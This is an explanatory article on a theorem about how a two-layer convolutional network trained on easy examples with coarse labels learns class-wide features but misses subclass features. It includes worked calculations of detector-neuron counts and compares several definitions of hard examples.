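# How gradient descent on easy examples learns class features in a two-layer convolutional network, and why hard examples are left behind

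## The network, the training rule and the question

A convolutional neural network is a classifier, best known from image recognition, that applies the same small filters to every part of its input. It is usually trained by gradient descent, which starts from random filters and changes them step by step so that the classifier makes fewer mistakes on labelled examples. Nobody can predict which filters a large network will end up with, but if the network has only two layers and the data is artificial with a known structure, mathematicians can follow each filter throughout training and prove which patterns it comes to respond to.

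*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduces its analysis with the example of telling cats from dogs. Most pictures show the animal's ears, and their shape is enough to classify it. A close-up of a cat's fur shows no ears, but the fur of a particular breed would also identify the animal. The training pictures contain fur as well as ears, so the information needed to classify the close-up is there to learn. The question is whether gradient descent learns it.

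In the mathematical version, each class has a common feature that nearly all its examples share (the ears). Each class is also divided into k subclasses, each with its own subclass feature (the fur of one breed). An easy example contains both the common feature and a subclass feature. A hard example lacks the common feature and contains some misleading material. The training labels are coarse, meaning they name only the class. Hong and colleagues wanted to explain why networks first trained on finer labels, such as "Persian cat" and "poodle", often do better afterwards on the coarse task. They use training with coarse labels as the comparison case, and most of the proof is about it.

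### Patches and neurons

An input X is a list of P vectors $x_1, \dots, x_P$, called patches, each made of d numbers. In a photograph, the patches can be small squares of pixels. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) gives the example of a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, split into 256 squares of 4 by 4 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each patch has 48 numbers. Hong and colleagues need a much larger d, and suggest treating a patch as the output of an intermediate layer of a deeper network. Their patches do not overlap. A few patches contain a feature, which is a fixed direction in d-dimensional space, plus a little random noise. The rest contain only noise.

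A neuron consists of a weight vector w, also of d numbers, and a single number b, the bias. Its response to a patch is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w, x_p\rangle + b), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

The inner product $\langle w, x_p\rangle$ is large when the patch points in roughly the same direction as w. The bias is negative here and works as a threshold: unless the inner product exceeds $|b|$, the neuron outputs zero. Each class c has m neurons of its own, and the score of the class is the sum of their responses over all patches,

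$$F_c(X) = \sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_{c,r}, x_p\rangle + b_{c,r}).$$

The network chooses the class with the higher score. A second layer of weights multiplies each neuron's response before the summation, but Hong and colleagues fix all of these weights at 1 and train only the first layer. Responses are never negative, so a cat neuron can only raise the cat score, and evidence against "cat" can count only by raising the dog score. In practical networks, all classes use the same neurons. Theoretical work of this kind often simplifies the network by giving each class a separate group, which removes the interactions between classes that make the equations hard to follow.

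Since w is the same for every patch, a feature trains the same vector wherever it appears in the input. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, calculated that in a related model with Gaussian inputs, a network with a separate filter for each position learns in exactly the same way but P times more slowly, provided that the contents of different positions are uncorrelated. Correlation can reduce the speedup from weight sharing. The patches of a cat picture are correlated because several of them carry the same feature, so the exact factor of P need not hold for the network described here.

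The threshold matters because most patches are noise. *Local Signal Adaptivity* (Karp, Winston and colleagues, 2021) shows how badly a classifier without one can do. Suppose an input has one informative patch, of length 1, and Q noise patches, whose noise has standard deviation $\log Q/\sqrt{Q}$ in every direction. A linear classifier adds up the inner products of all the patches with the informative direction, so the signal contributes 1 and the noise adds an error with standard deviation $\log Q$. With 10,000 noise patches (a worked example that is not in the paper), the error has a standard deviation of about 9.2, and the classifier is wrong about 46 per cent of the time. Each noise patch typically contributes only about 0.09, so a threshold of one half would remove all the noise terms in nearly every input and keep the signal.

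Hong and colleagues give the same reason for their threshold, but their argument overstates how fast the noise grows. They let it grow in proportion to P, whereas independent errors grow in proportion to $\sqrt{P}$. With this correction, the argument shows that a linear classifier fails only if P exceeds d by some logarithmic factors, but the paper's conditions allow P to be as small as roughly $\sqrt{d}$. The error affects their remark about linear models but not the main theorem.

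Hong and colleagues set the biases by a fixed rule instead of training them by gradient descent. All biases start at the same negative value, and after every step a neuron's bias falls by the length of the change in its weight vector divided by $\log^5 d$. The neuron's threshold therefore rises by a small fraction of its growth. The rule depends on each neuron's own growth because neurons for common features grow faster than neurons for subclass features, and a single schedule would favour one group over the other. Karp and colleagues let gradient descent learn the bias in a smaller network with a single filter, so the hand-set rule makes the proof easier but isn't necessary for thresholds to arise.

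### The training step

Training needs a measure of error. The network first turns its scores into probabilities,

$$q_c(X) = \frac{e^{F_c(X)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{F_{c'}(X)}},$$

and the cross-entropy loss on an example with true class y is $-\log q_y(X)$. It is zero if the network gives the true class probability 1, about 0.69 if it gives one half, and grows without bound as the probability approaches zero.

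To see how an example moves the weights, differentiate in two stages. Raising the score of the true class changes the loss at the rate $-(1-q_y)$. Raising the score of the wrong class changes it at the rate given by that class's probability, and with two classes this is again $1-q_y$, now with a plus sign. A small change in a neuron's weight vector, in turn, changes the score of its class through the patches on which the neuron is active, and through no others. Multiplying the two gives the gradient step. For two classes one can write it as

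$$w_{c,r} \leftarrow w_{c,r} + \frac{\eta}{NP}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \pm\,\bigl(1-q_{y_n}(X_n)\bigr)\sum_{p\ \text{active}} x_{n,p},$$

with a plus sign for examples of the neuron's own class c and a minus sign for examples of the other class. Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step, and N is the number of examples in the batch. Every batch contains only easy examples, in equal numbers from each subclass, and the proof treats each batch as a fresh draw.

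The formula adds to a cat neuron the cat patches on which it is active and subtracts the dog patches on which it is active. A neuron that is active on no patch does not change. The factor $1-q_y$ scales everything an example contributes, for all features alike. At the start, all scores are close to zero, so both classes have probability about one half and the factor is about one half for every example. It falls to 0.047 when the true class leads by 3 points and to 0.0009 when it leads by 7. An example that the network already classifies confidently therefore barely changes the weights, even if all the confidence comes from its ears and none from its fur.

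### Where this kind of analysis came from

The first proofs about networks on patches used inputs with no visible features, so they could not show which of two features a network would learn. Mori and Weber trace this work back to Brutzkus and Globerson in 2017 and Du and co-authors in 2018, who drew every patch from a Gaussian distribution, used a fixed "teacher" network to produce the target outputs, and showed that gradient descent could recover the teacher's filter.

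Yu, Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Nonlinear Convolutional Neural Networks*, study inputs in which one patch equals the "key pattern" of the input's class and the remaining patches are random directions orthogonal to both key patterns. Each filter's response is its largest over the patches, or zero if none is positive, and is added to the output with a fixed weight of +1 or −1. They prove that during training some filters turn towards the key pattern and grow much faster than the others, until they dominate the output and the network classifies perfectly. They also ran a test on images, each made of nine shrunken handwritten digits, with a "1" somewhere in each positive example and a "6" in each negative one. Of the 200 filters, most of those with weight +1 came to look like a "1", and most of those with weight −1 like a "6".

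Two features of that model limit how far it applies to ears and fur. Its loss is the output multiplied by minus the label (+1 or −1), so the slope of the loss never changes. Each example keeps contributing to the gradient at full strength however well the network classifies it, so confidence gained from one feature cannot cut short the learning of another. The noise is also very weak. The conditions set by Yu and colleagues prevent one of their theorems from covering data that no linear classifier can separate, although they present it as doing so. With ten patches, their argument for inseparable data needs noise of size 0.22 or more, while the theorem needs noise below about 0.0000005. Karp and colleagues described the 2019 noise as low enough for a linear classifier to cope with, which is correct for the range the theorem covers. Their own model has far stronger noise and a loss whose slope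 shrinks as confidence rises, but it still has only one feature.

Allen-Zhu and Li introduced several features per class in December 2020. A car is recognisable by its headlights, wheels or windows, and a picture taken from the front may not show the wheels. They called such data "multi-view". Their model already used separate neurons for each class, cross-entropy loss and orthogonal features. In it, the random initial weights largely determine which of a class's two features the network learns. The training set includes pictures that lack this feature, and the network fits them through their noise. Hong and colleagues kept most of this construction but made some features more frequent than others. Every training example of a class contains the common feature, but only one in k contains a given subclass feature, so frequency, rather than the random initial weights, determines which feature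 the network learns.

### The notation of the theorem, and the theorem

All the statements in the 2024 paper concern what happens as d, the dimension of a patch, grows without limit while the other quantities grow or shrink with it. A quantity is o(1) if it tends to zero, and Ω(1) if it stays above some fixed positive number, which could be 0.4 or 0.01. $O(f)$ means at most a constant times f, and $\Theta(f)$ means between two positive constant multiples of f, so f gives only the order of magnitude. poly(d) means some fixed power of d, and polylog(d) means some fixed power of the logarithm of d, which eventually grows more slowly than any positive power of d.

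"With high probability" means that the chance of failure, over both the random initial weights and the random choice of examples, tends to zero. For Allen-Zhu and Li and for Karp and colleagues, this chance falls faster than any inverse power of their growing parameter. Hong and colleagues bound it by the product of m, k, N, P and the number of training steps, divided by a power of d that grows faster than that product.

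Results of this form give no error rate for any particular network, and "sufficiently large d" can mean a very large d. The conditions in Hong and colleagues' appendix require k to be at least $s^*\log^5 d$ and at most $d^{0.4}$. Here $s^*$, the approximate number of patches in an example that carry a given feature, is a power of log d higher than the fifteenth. With all hidden constants set to 1 (a calculation the paper does not make), both requirements can hold only once d reaches about $10^{122}$. Hong and colleagues believe that wider ranges would work and say they chose theirs to keep a long proof manageable. That is plausible, but the theorem as stated doesn't predict how a network of ordinary size will behave.

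Hong and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a network trained with coarse labels on easy examples alone reaches a training loss of o(1) within poly(d) steps, and from then on misclassifies a new easy example with probability o(1). It misclassifies a new hard example with probability Ω(1) at every step from the first, for up to poly(d) steps of training.

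## What makes an example easy or hard

The theorem gives opposite results for easy and hard examples. Hong and colleagues classify an example as easy or hard by what each of its patches contains, regardless of how well a network performs on it.

### The data model

The model starts with d directions in d-dimensional space, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others (an orthonormal basis). Two of them are the common features, $v_+$ for cats and $v_-$ for dogs. Another 2k are the subclass features, $v_{+,c}$ and $v_{-,c}$, one for each breed. The remaining directions are unrelated to either class. Because the features are at right angles, a neuron that points exactly along the cat-ear direction does not respond to Persian fur. Because they have the same length, ears and fur are equally conspicuous within a picture, and the only difference is that ears appear in more pictures.

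Generating an easy cat of breed c takes two passes over its P patches. In the first pass, each patch independently receives the common feature with probability $s^*/P$. In the second, each patch still without a feature receives the subclass feature, with a probability that again gives $s^*$ such patches on average. The patches that remain are pure noise. The three kinds of patch are

$$\text{common: } \alpha_p v_+ + \zeta_p, \qquad \text{subclass: } \alpha_p v_{+,c} + \zeta_p, \qquad \text{noise: } \zeta_p .$$

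Here $\alpha_p$ is a random number very close to 1, and $\zeta_p$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $1/(\sqrt{d}\,\log^{10} d)$ in every direction. The noise vector then has a length of about $1/\log^{10} d$, so the signal-to-noise ratio of a feature patch is about $\log^{10} d$. Features appear in random positions, so the network can't learn anything useful from their location.

An easy example could by chance receive no common feature. The probability is about $e^{-s^*}$ (a calculation not in the paper), which is 5 per cent for $s^* = 3$ but negligible for the values of $s^*$ that the theorem requires.

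A hard cat of the same breed differs from an easy one in three ways:

1. Noise patches replace all the common-feature patches.
2. Some patches without the subclass feature carry a weak copy of the other class's common feature, $x_p = \alpha_p^\dagger v_- + \zeta_p$. On average there are $s^\dagger$ of them, with $s^\dagger$ at least 1.
3. One noise patch has a much larger standard deviation than the others.

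The weak copies and the large noise patch are the distractors. Each weak copy has a strength of at least $1/\log^4 d$, and $s^\dagger$ times the greatest allowed strength is at most of order $1/\log d$. A neuron's threshold rises by only $1/\log^5 d$ of its growth, so a dog-ear neuron that has grown enough can respond even to a weak dog ear. The large noise patch has only a small component in any one direction, because its standard deviation is at most $1/\text{polylog}(d)$, but its $d$ components together make it longer than a feature vector.

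An input's correct label is cat if at least one patch carries $v_+$ or one of the $v_{+,c}$, not counting weak copies. A hard cat example with faint dog ears is therefore still a cat. The rule for dogs is the same with the signs exchanged.

Hong and colleagues train only on easy examples because, they say, these should make up most of any realistic dataset. They admit that this choice exaggerates the effect. The abstract of the first version, *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2023), describes hard examples as ones whose common features are "missing or weak in strength". But the formal definition in both versions covers only missing features, so the theorem does not apply to an image of a cat whose ears are half in shadow, even though the abstract's description does.

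### An easy cat and a hard cat, patch by patch

The following inputs are made up to illustrate the rules, and their sizes are far too small for the theorem. There are two breeds of cat (Persian and Siamese) and two of dog (poodle and beagle), so k = 2. Each input has P = 8 patches of d = 6 numbers, and $s^*$ = 2. The six numbers are the amounts of cat ears, dog ears, Persian fur, Siamese fur, poodle fur and beagle fur, in that order.

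| Patch | Easy Persian | Hard Persian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.02, −0.01, 0.00, 0.03, −0.02, 0.01) noise | the same |
| 2 | (1.01, 0.02, −0.01, 0.00, 0.01, −0.03) cat ears | (−0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0.00, −0.01, 0.02) noise |
| 3 | (0.00, 0.02, −0.03, 0.01, 0.01, −0.02) noise | (0.00, 0.22, −0.03, 0.01, 0.01, −0.02) weak dog ears |
| 4 | (0.01, −0.02, 0.98, 0.01, 0.00, 0.02) Persian fur | the same |
| 5 | (0.99, −0.01, 0.02, −0.02, 0.00, 0.01) cat ears | (0.01, 0.00, −0.02, 0.02, 0.03, −0.01) noise |
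| 6 | (−0.01, 0.03, 0.01, 0.00, −0.02, 0.00) noise | (−0.31, 0.27, 0.12, −0.40, 0.22, −0.18) large noise |
| 7 | (0.02, 0.00, 1.02, −0.01, 0.03, −0.01) Persian fur | the same |
| 8 | (0.00, −0.02, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, −0.03) noise | the same |

Six dimensions are too few to show patch 6 in its true proportions. Its length here is 0.65, less than that of a feature.

A classifier with one neuron for each of the six features, all with a threshold of 0.1, gives the easy Persian a cat score of 3.60 and a dog score of 0. It gives the hard Persian 1.82 for cat and 0.41 for dog, so it still classifies it correctly by a wide margin. With only the two ear neurons and none of the four fur neurons, the classifier still gets the easy Persian right, with 1.80 for cat and 0 for dog, but it gets the hard one wrong, with 0 for cat and 0.29 for dog. If the numbers in patch 6 had the opposite signs, the ears-only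 classifier would get the hard Persian right, with 0.21 for cat and 0.12 for dog.

So the hard input contains much more evidence for the right answer than for the wrong one, and such examples are hard only for a classifier that hasn't learned fur. The imbalance is even greater in the full model, where about $s^*$ patches contain fur at full strength and the weak copies typically add up to no more than the order of $1/\log d$.

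### Missing views, slow features and wrong labels

Other researchers mean different things by a hard example, and results about one kind do not automatically carry over to another.

Hard examples in the cat-and-dog model most closely resemble the single-view examples of Allen-Zhu and Li. In their introductory version, each class has two features. Both appear in 80 per cent of the examples, only the first in 10 per cent, and only the second in the other 10 per cent. A car seen from the front shows headlights but not wheels, so it is hard for a network that happened to learn wheels and easy for one that happened to learn headlights. In the cat-and-dog model, hard examples always lack the common feature, which every network learns, so the same examples are hard for every network.

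The two models put misleading material in different places. Allen-Zhu and Li treat it as a normal part of any picture (a headlight can look a little like a cat's eye), and make it stronger in examples with both views than in single-view ones. Hong and colleagues keep it out of easy examples altogether. Allen-Zhu and Li's formal definition of a single-view example also makes the second view weak instead of absent. Its total weight is of the order of the number of classes raised to the power −0.01. With 100 classes and all constants set to 1, that comes to about 0.95 (again a calculation the paper does not make), so the second view is hardly weak. It becomes weak only when the number of classes is astronomically large.

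A feature can also be slow to learn because it is weak. *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization* (Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) uses inputs of three patches. One patch holds a weak feature in every example, another holds a strong feature in a fraction α of the examples and is blank in the rest, and the third is noise. In the paper's toy experiment, the strong feature has strength 1 and occurs in 90 per cent of the examples, while the weak one has strength 0.2. Each neuron cubes the inner product of its weights with a patch, so its early growth along a feature is proportional to the feature's frequency times the cube of its strength. With these values, a neuron equally aligned with both features would at first grow about 110 times faster along the strong one (this calculation is not in the paper).

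Here the slowly learned feature is the more common of the two, but it is faint. A network that learned it could classify every example. Persian fur is as strong a feature as the ears, but it is learned slowly because it occurs in only one cat in k. The difference matters for remedies, since making a faint feature stronger is a different intervention from showing a rare one more often.

*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of hard example. Mislabelled examples have had their label randomly changed to an incorrect one. Rare examples come from groups with only a handful of members in the dataset. Complex examples need a more elaborate classifier, or more data, than the rest. In a dataset that mixes handwritten digits with photographs, the photographs are the complex examples.

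The hard cats fit none of these categories well. Their labels are correct by construction. Fur has the same mathematical form as ears, so it is no more complex. Fur is not rare in this sense either, because the theorem's conditions guarantee more than d examples of every breed in every training batch. It is rare only relative to ears, and the proof has to show that this relative rarity is enough to keep the network from learning it.

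### Measuring hardness during training

With real photographs nobody has a list of the features, so practitioners judge difficulty from what the network does. They save the network at T checkpoints during training and look at its answers. Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, a study of tissue images, define several scores of this kind. Four of them are enough here:

- Learning speed is the fraction of checkpoints at which the network's answer agrees with the label. A low value means a hard example.
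- The forgetting score is the number of times the answer goes from right at one checkpoint to wrong at the next. A high value means hard.
- The margin over training is the score of the labelled class minus the highest score of any other class, averaged over the checkpoints. A low value means hard.
- The error norm is the average length of the vector $q - e_y$, where q lists the predicted probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. A high value means hard.

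With two classes, the error norm at one checkpoint is $\sqrt{2}\,(1-q_y)$. The factor $1-q_y$ also scales an example's contribution to the gradient step, so an example with a high error norm can still move the weights, regardless of why its error is high.

The scores are more closely correlated than their definitions suggest. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, found that a single ranking accounts for about 85 per cent of the variation in the scores, although scores from any one training run are noisy. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) also cites a rank correlation of 0.78 between the error norm and a memorisation score, which measures how much the network's success on an example depends on having trained on it.

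These measurements depend on the network, the training set and the moment in training, unlike the contents of an input. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) describes training in which new images are generated to be difficult for the current network. Early in training, the difficult images of school buses had unusual colours. Later ones had unusual shapes and viewpoints. In the theorem, by contrast, a hard cat image stays hard throughout training.

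### Three test pictures

Consider a close-up of Persian fur, an ordinary cat picture with the label "dog", and a cat lying on a dog's bed.

The close-up originally motivated the theory, but it meets only part of the definition of a hard example. It lacks the common feature, but a clean close-up also has no distractors, so it counts as neither easy nor hard. To be hard, it needs something like a blurred dog's ear in one corner and a patch of glare. Allen-Zhu and Li would class it as a single-view example with or without the glare. In the model of Nguyen and colleagues, it resembles the inputs with a blank patch, except that their slow feature would have to be something all cats share. When they sorted real photographs by how early a network learned them, many of those learned late showed only part of the object.

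The mislabelled cat cannot occur in any of these models. Its contents make it as easy as an example can be, since both the ears and the fur are present. A network that has learned ears will confidently classify it as a cat, but that answer will be an error under any measure that compares it with the label.

The picture of the cat on the dog's bed has the common feature, so it isn't hard in the theorem's sense, but it isn't strictly easy either, because easy examples contain nothing that suggests the other class. Allen-Zhu and Li would treat it as a normal example with both views and some material from another class. The bed's effect on a real network depends on the training set. If most of the dog pictures include beds, the network may learn beds as a dog feature.

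To compare the practical scores for these pictures, suppose a network gives the labelled class the following leads over the other class at five checkpoints. The leads are invented, and the scores follow from them by the definitions above. The mislabelled picture is the ordinary cat with its label changed, so its leads are the ordinary cat's with the signs reversed.

| Picture | Leads | Learning speed | Forgetting score | Margin | Error norm |
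|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 1, 3, 5, 6, 7 | 1.0 | 0 | 4.4 | 0.09 |
| Cat on a dog's bed | 1, −1, 1, 2, 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.41 |
| Fur close-up | −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Mislabelled cat | −1, −3, −5, −6, −7 | 0.0 | 0 | −4.4 | 1.32 |

Learning speed, margin and error norm all rank the mislabelled cat as the hardest picture, well ahead of the close-up. The forgetting score puts it level with the ordinary cat, because the network never learned its label and so could not forget it. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) defines the score as a running count that rises only when accuracy on the example falls, so anyone who uses it has to handle never-learned examples separately.

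The rise in the close-up's lead at the last checkpoint is also ambiguous. If the picture is in the training set, the network may have begun to fit it using its noise, which would increase the lead even if the network had learned nothing about fur.

Combining measurements over time helps to separate hard but correctly labelled examples from mislabelled ones. In a study of medical images, *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) found that the uncertainty of the predictions did not reliably distinguish the two. It was more useful to track whether the predictions matched the labels, because they matched intermittently for hard but correctly labelled images and persistently failed to match for most mislabelled ones. Maini and colleagues instead train a network on half of the data, continue on the other half, and record when it begins to get each example from the first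 half wrong. This happens quickly for mislabelled examples and slowly for rare ones.

Early forgetting alone does not always distinguish mislabeled pictures from correctly labeled ones with misleading backgrounds. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes, it relied on the background, so horses against the sky and aeroplanes on green backgrounds were among the first examples it forgot, even though their labels were correct.

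## Which neurons can learn a class feature

Before training, the d entries of every weight vector are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, which Hong and colleagues keep below $1/d^3$. A neuron that does not activate on cat ears learns nothing from them, so the initial weights strongly affect which neurons can learn which feature.

### The threshold at the start

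Leaving noise aside, a neuron responds to a feature v if its overlap with v, meaning the inner product $\langle w, v\rangle$, exceeds its threshold. All thresholds start at

$$|b| = \sigma_0\sqrt{(4+2c_0)\log d},$$

where log is the natural logarithm and $c_0$ is a small constant between 0 and 0.1. Each class has $m = \Theta(d^{2+2c_0})$ neurons.

Since v has length 1, the overlap is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_0$. Overlaps with perpendicular directions are independent. For counting purposes, we can therefore treat a neuron as a list of d independent draws from this Gaussian, one for each direction in the model.

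A rule of thumb explains the choice of threshold, though the paper does not put it this way. The largest of n standard Gaussian draws is about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ when n is large. A single neuron's largest overlap with any of the d directions is therefore about $\sigma_0\sqrt{2\log d}$, far below the threshold, so a typical neuron responds to no feature. But the largest overlap that any of the m neurons has with one given feature is about $\sigma_0\sqrt{(4+4c_0)\log d}$, which is just above the threshold. Each feature should therefore have a few neurons that respond to it, called its detector neurons, and these should hardly ever respond to a second feature.

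### Counting the detectors

For a standard Gaussian variable g and a large number T,

$$\mathbb{P}[g \ge T] \approx \frac{1}{T\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-T^2/2}.$$

Setting $T = \sqrt{(4+2c_0)\log d}$ turns the exponential into a power of d, because $e^{-(2+c_0)\log d} = d^{-(2+c_0)}$. The probability that a neuron responds to a given feature is therefore

$$p \approx \frac{d^{-(2+c_0)}}{\sqrt{2\pi(4+2c_0)\log d}}.$$

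A detector must also be silent on the other d − 1 directions. The chance that it responds to at least one of them is at most about $dp$, which is smaller than $1/d$, so this requirement removes almost nobody from the count. With exactly $d^{2+2c_0}$ neurons, the expected number of detectors is

$$mp \approx \frac{d^{c_0}}{\sqrt{2\pi(4+2c_0)\log d}}.$$

This agrees with the order of magnitude that Hong and colleagues prove, $d^{c_0}/\sqrt{\log d}$. Their Gaussian tail formula has a stray factor of one half, which makes their upper bound on the probability too low. This error doesn't change the order of magnitude, but it does affect calculations at a particular size.

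The formal definition leaves a small margin on both sides of the threshold. A detector's overlap with its own feature must exceed the threshold computed with $\log d + 1/\log^5 d$ in place of $\log d$, and its other overlaps must fall below the threshold computed with $\log d - 1/\log^5 d$. Without the margin, a neuron at the threshold might respond to one cat's ears and not to another's, depending on the noise in the patch. Only about $4/\log^5 d$ of the neurons that would otherwise qualify fall between the two limits.

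*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) uses a similar neuron count for sparse autoencoders, which are networks that reconstruct their input from a small number of active neurons. With M neurons and n features, it shows that each feature has its own neuron, whose overlap with that feature is nearly $\sqrt{2\log(M/n)}$ standard deviations and whose overlap with any other feature is at most slightly more than $2\sqrt{\log n}$. These bounds imply that M must be larger than about $n^3$ for the first number to exceed the second. As with cat ears, given enough random neurons, some will favour a single feature by chance.

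*Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) instead counts neurons after the first gradient step. If a random neuron has probability p of being well aligned with a feature after that step, then with high probability at least $mp/4$ of the m neurons are. Because the gradient depends on the training data, this count could be higher for frequent features from the start, unlike the count by Hong and colleagues, which uses only the random weights.

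### An equal start for ears and fur

The expected number of detectors for a feature depends on d and $c_0$, not on how often the feature occurs. Gaussian weights have the same distribution in every direction and all features have length 1, so cat ears, Persian fur and dog ears have the same expected number of detectors among the cat neurons, even though ears occur in k times as many pictures as the fur of any one breed.

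The actual numbers differ by chance. The neurons are independent, so the number of detectors for a feature follows a binomial distribution, and the Chernoff bound limits how far it strays from its mean. The probability that the number is more than a fraction δ above or below $mp$ is at most

$$2\,e^{-\delta^2 mp/3}.$$

With $\delta = 1/\log^5 d$, the exponent is $mp/(3\log^{10} d)$. Since $mp$ grows like a power of $d$, this exponent eventually exceeds any multiple of $\log d$, so the sum of the failure probabilities over all $d$ directions tends to zero. Hong and colleagues conclude that the numbers of detectors for any two features differ by a fraction of at most order $1/\log^5 d$.

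Detectors of different features also start with similar strengths. With high probability, no overlap in the whole network exceeds $\sigma_0\sqrt{10\log d}$, which is about 1.5 times the threshold, so no fur or ear detector starts out much stronger than the others. The network's total responses to a patch with ears and a patch with fur are close, and both are tiny because $\sigma_0$ is tiny. Any large difference between these responses at the end of training must have arisen during training.

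This equality matters because, if ears had started with many more detectors, the network might have learned them more readily for that reason alone, and the theorem would show little about the effect of frequency.

### How large the network has to be

The proof requires $d^{c_0}$ to be large, but $c_0$ is less than 0.1, so $d^{c_0}$ grows very slowly with $d$. The following figures set the hidden constant in the number of neurons to 1 and $c_0$ to its upper limit of 0.1. They come from the formula above and do not appear in the paper. The last column treats the number of detectors as a Poisson variable, which is an excellent approximation because there are many neurons and each is very unlikely to be a detector.

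| Dimension of a patch, d | Neurons per class, $d^{2.2}$ | Threshold divided by $\sigma_0$ | Expected detectors per feature | Chance that a feature has none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | $4.0 \times 10^6$ | 5.4 | 0.15 | 86% |
| $10^6$ | $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ | 7.6 | 0.21 | 81% |
| $6 \times 10^{14}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{32}$ | 12.0 | 1.0 | 37% |
| $10^{20}$ | $10^{44}$ | 13.9 | 2.9 | 6% |
| $10^{30}$ | $10^{66}$ | 17.0 | 23 | below one in a billion |

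The expected number passes one only near $d = 6 \times 10^{14}$. At this $d$, the numerator, $d^{0.1}$, is about 30.0. Since $\log d$ is 34.0, the denominator is $\sqrt{2\pi \times 4.2} \times \sqrt{34.0} = 5.14 \times 5.83 = 30.0$.

An average of one detector per feature is not enough for the argument, because more than a third of all features would have none, and the number of detectors would not be nearly equal across features. Limiting typical fluctuations to 10 per cent requires an average of about 100, and therefore $d$ around $10^{37}$. The fluctuations fall to $1/\log^5 d$, the accuracy stated in the paper, only at about $d = 10^{306}$. Smaller values of $c_0$ require even larger $d$. With $c_0 = 0.05$, the average reaches one only near $d = 8 \times 10^{32}$.

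These figures depend heavily on the constant factor in the number of neurons, which the theorem leaves unspecified. A wider network lowers the required dimension. At d = 1,000, about seven times as many neurons, or 28 million per class, would give each feature one detector on average. If the constant in the final count is set to 1, which makes the network about five times wider, the number of detectors is exactly $d^{0.1}/\sqrt{\log d}$ and the average passes one near $d = 3 \times 10^5$. A lower threshold would also produce more detectors, but if it were too low, neurons would respond to several features at once.

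If a network had too few neurons, the features it could learn would depend on chance. With the figures for d = 1,000, the cat neurons would most likely include no detector of cat ears, so it would not matter how often ears appear in the training pictures. This would be closer to the outcome Allen-Zhu and Li describe, in which the random initial weights largely determine which feature a network learns. Hong and colleagues make the network wide enough to remove this element of chance.

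### How the bias keeps detectors silent on noise

A noise patch in an easy example has a length of about $1/\log^{10} d$, so a neuron's initial inner product with it has a standard deviation of about $\sigma_0/\log^{10} d$. The threshold is more than $\sigma_0$. At d = 1,000, the inner product would have to be more than a billion standard deviations from its mean to activate the neuron (again calculated from the paper's settings). The largest of these inner products over all neurons, examples and patches stays below the order of $\sigma_0/\log^9 d$.

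As a neuron's weights grow, its inner products with noise grow in proportion, so a fixed threshold might no longer be enough to block the noise. The bias update therefore raises the threshold in step with the weights.

Suppose an ear detector's weights grow by an amount Δ in the direction of cat ears. Three quantities then change:

- Its inner product with a cat-ear patch rises by about Δ.
- Its inner product with a noise patch, or with a patch that carries another feature, changes by at most the order of $\Delta/\log^9 d$.
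- Its threshold rises by about $\Delta/\log^5 d$.

The threshold subtracts only a negligible part of the response to ears, but it grows faster than any response to the ordinary noise in training examples can. This guarantee does not extend to hard examples, which have a noise patch large enough to activate many neurons.

Allen-Zhu and Li used a fixed schedule for the thresholds in an earlier analysis of a different problem, but here one would strongly favour ears. The training dynamics make a fur detector grow about k times more slowly than an ear detector. If every threshold rose by $\Delta/\log^5 d$ while a fur detector's overlap rose by only $\Delta/k$, the threshold would rise faster, because the theorem requires k to be larger than $\log^5 d$. The fur detectors would eventually stop activating, and the schedule would be the cause of the failure to learn fur.

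### Why detectors stay detectors

A ReLU neuron can switch on or off for a feature as its weights and bias change. If this happened often, the initial count would soon be out of date. Hong and colleagues rule out frequent switching by induction, showing that if the detectors have behaved properly up to one step, they still do at the next.

Suppose an ear detector among the cat neurons has so far been active only on patches with cat ears. These patches occur only in cat pictures, so they all enter the gradient step with a plus sign. The step therefore moves the weights towards the ear direction, with a little averaged noise added. The neuron's inner product with ears rises by much more than its threshold does, so it still responds to ears at the next step. For fur and noise, the threshold rises by more than the inner product does, so the neuron is even further from responding to them. The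 same argument then applies to the following step. It also works for fur detectors, though fewer patches contribute to each update. The argument relies on using a fresh batch at every step, which makes the noise in the new patches independent of the weights.

The random initial weights do not depend on the classes, so the cat neurons include about as many detectors of dog features, such as dog ears and poodle fur, as of cat features. Each gradient step subtracts the dog patches that activate a cat neuron from its weights, and its response to a dog feature never exceeds what it was before training. Among the cat neurons, only detectors of cat features can become strong.

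Most neurons never change. A neuron that starts below the lower limit for every class feature outputs zero on every patch of every training example, so it receives no gradient and keeps its random initial weights. When d = 1,000, the paper's upper limit on k allows at most 15 breeds per class. With 15 breeds per class there are 32 features, and the figures above give about five detectors among four million cat neurons.

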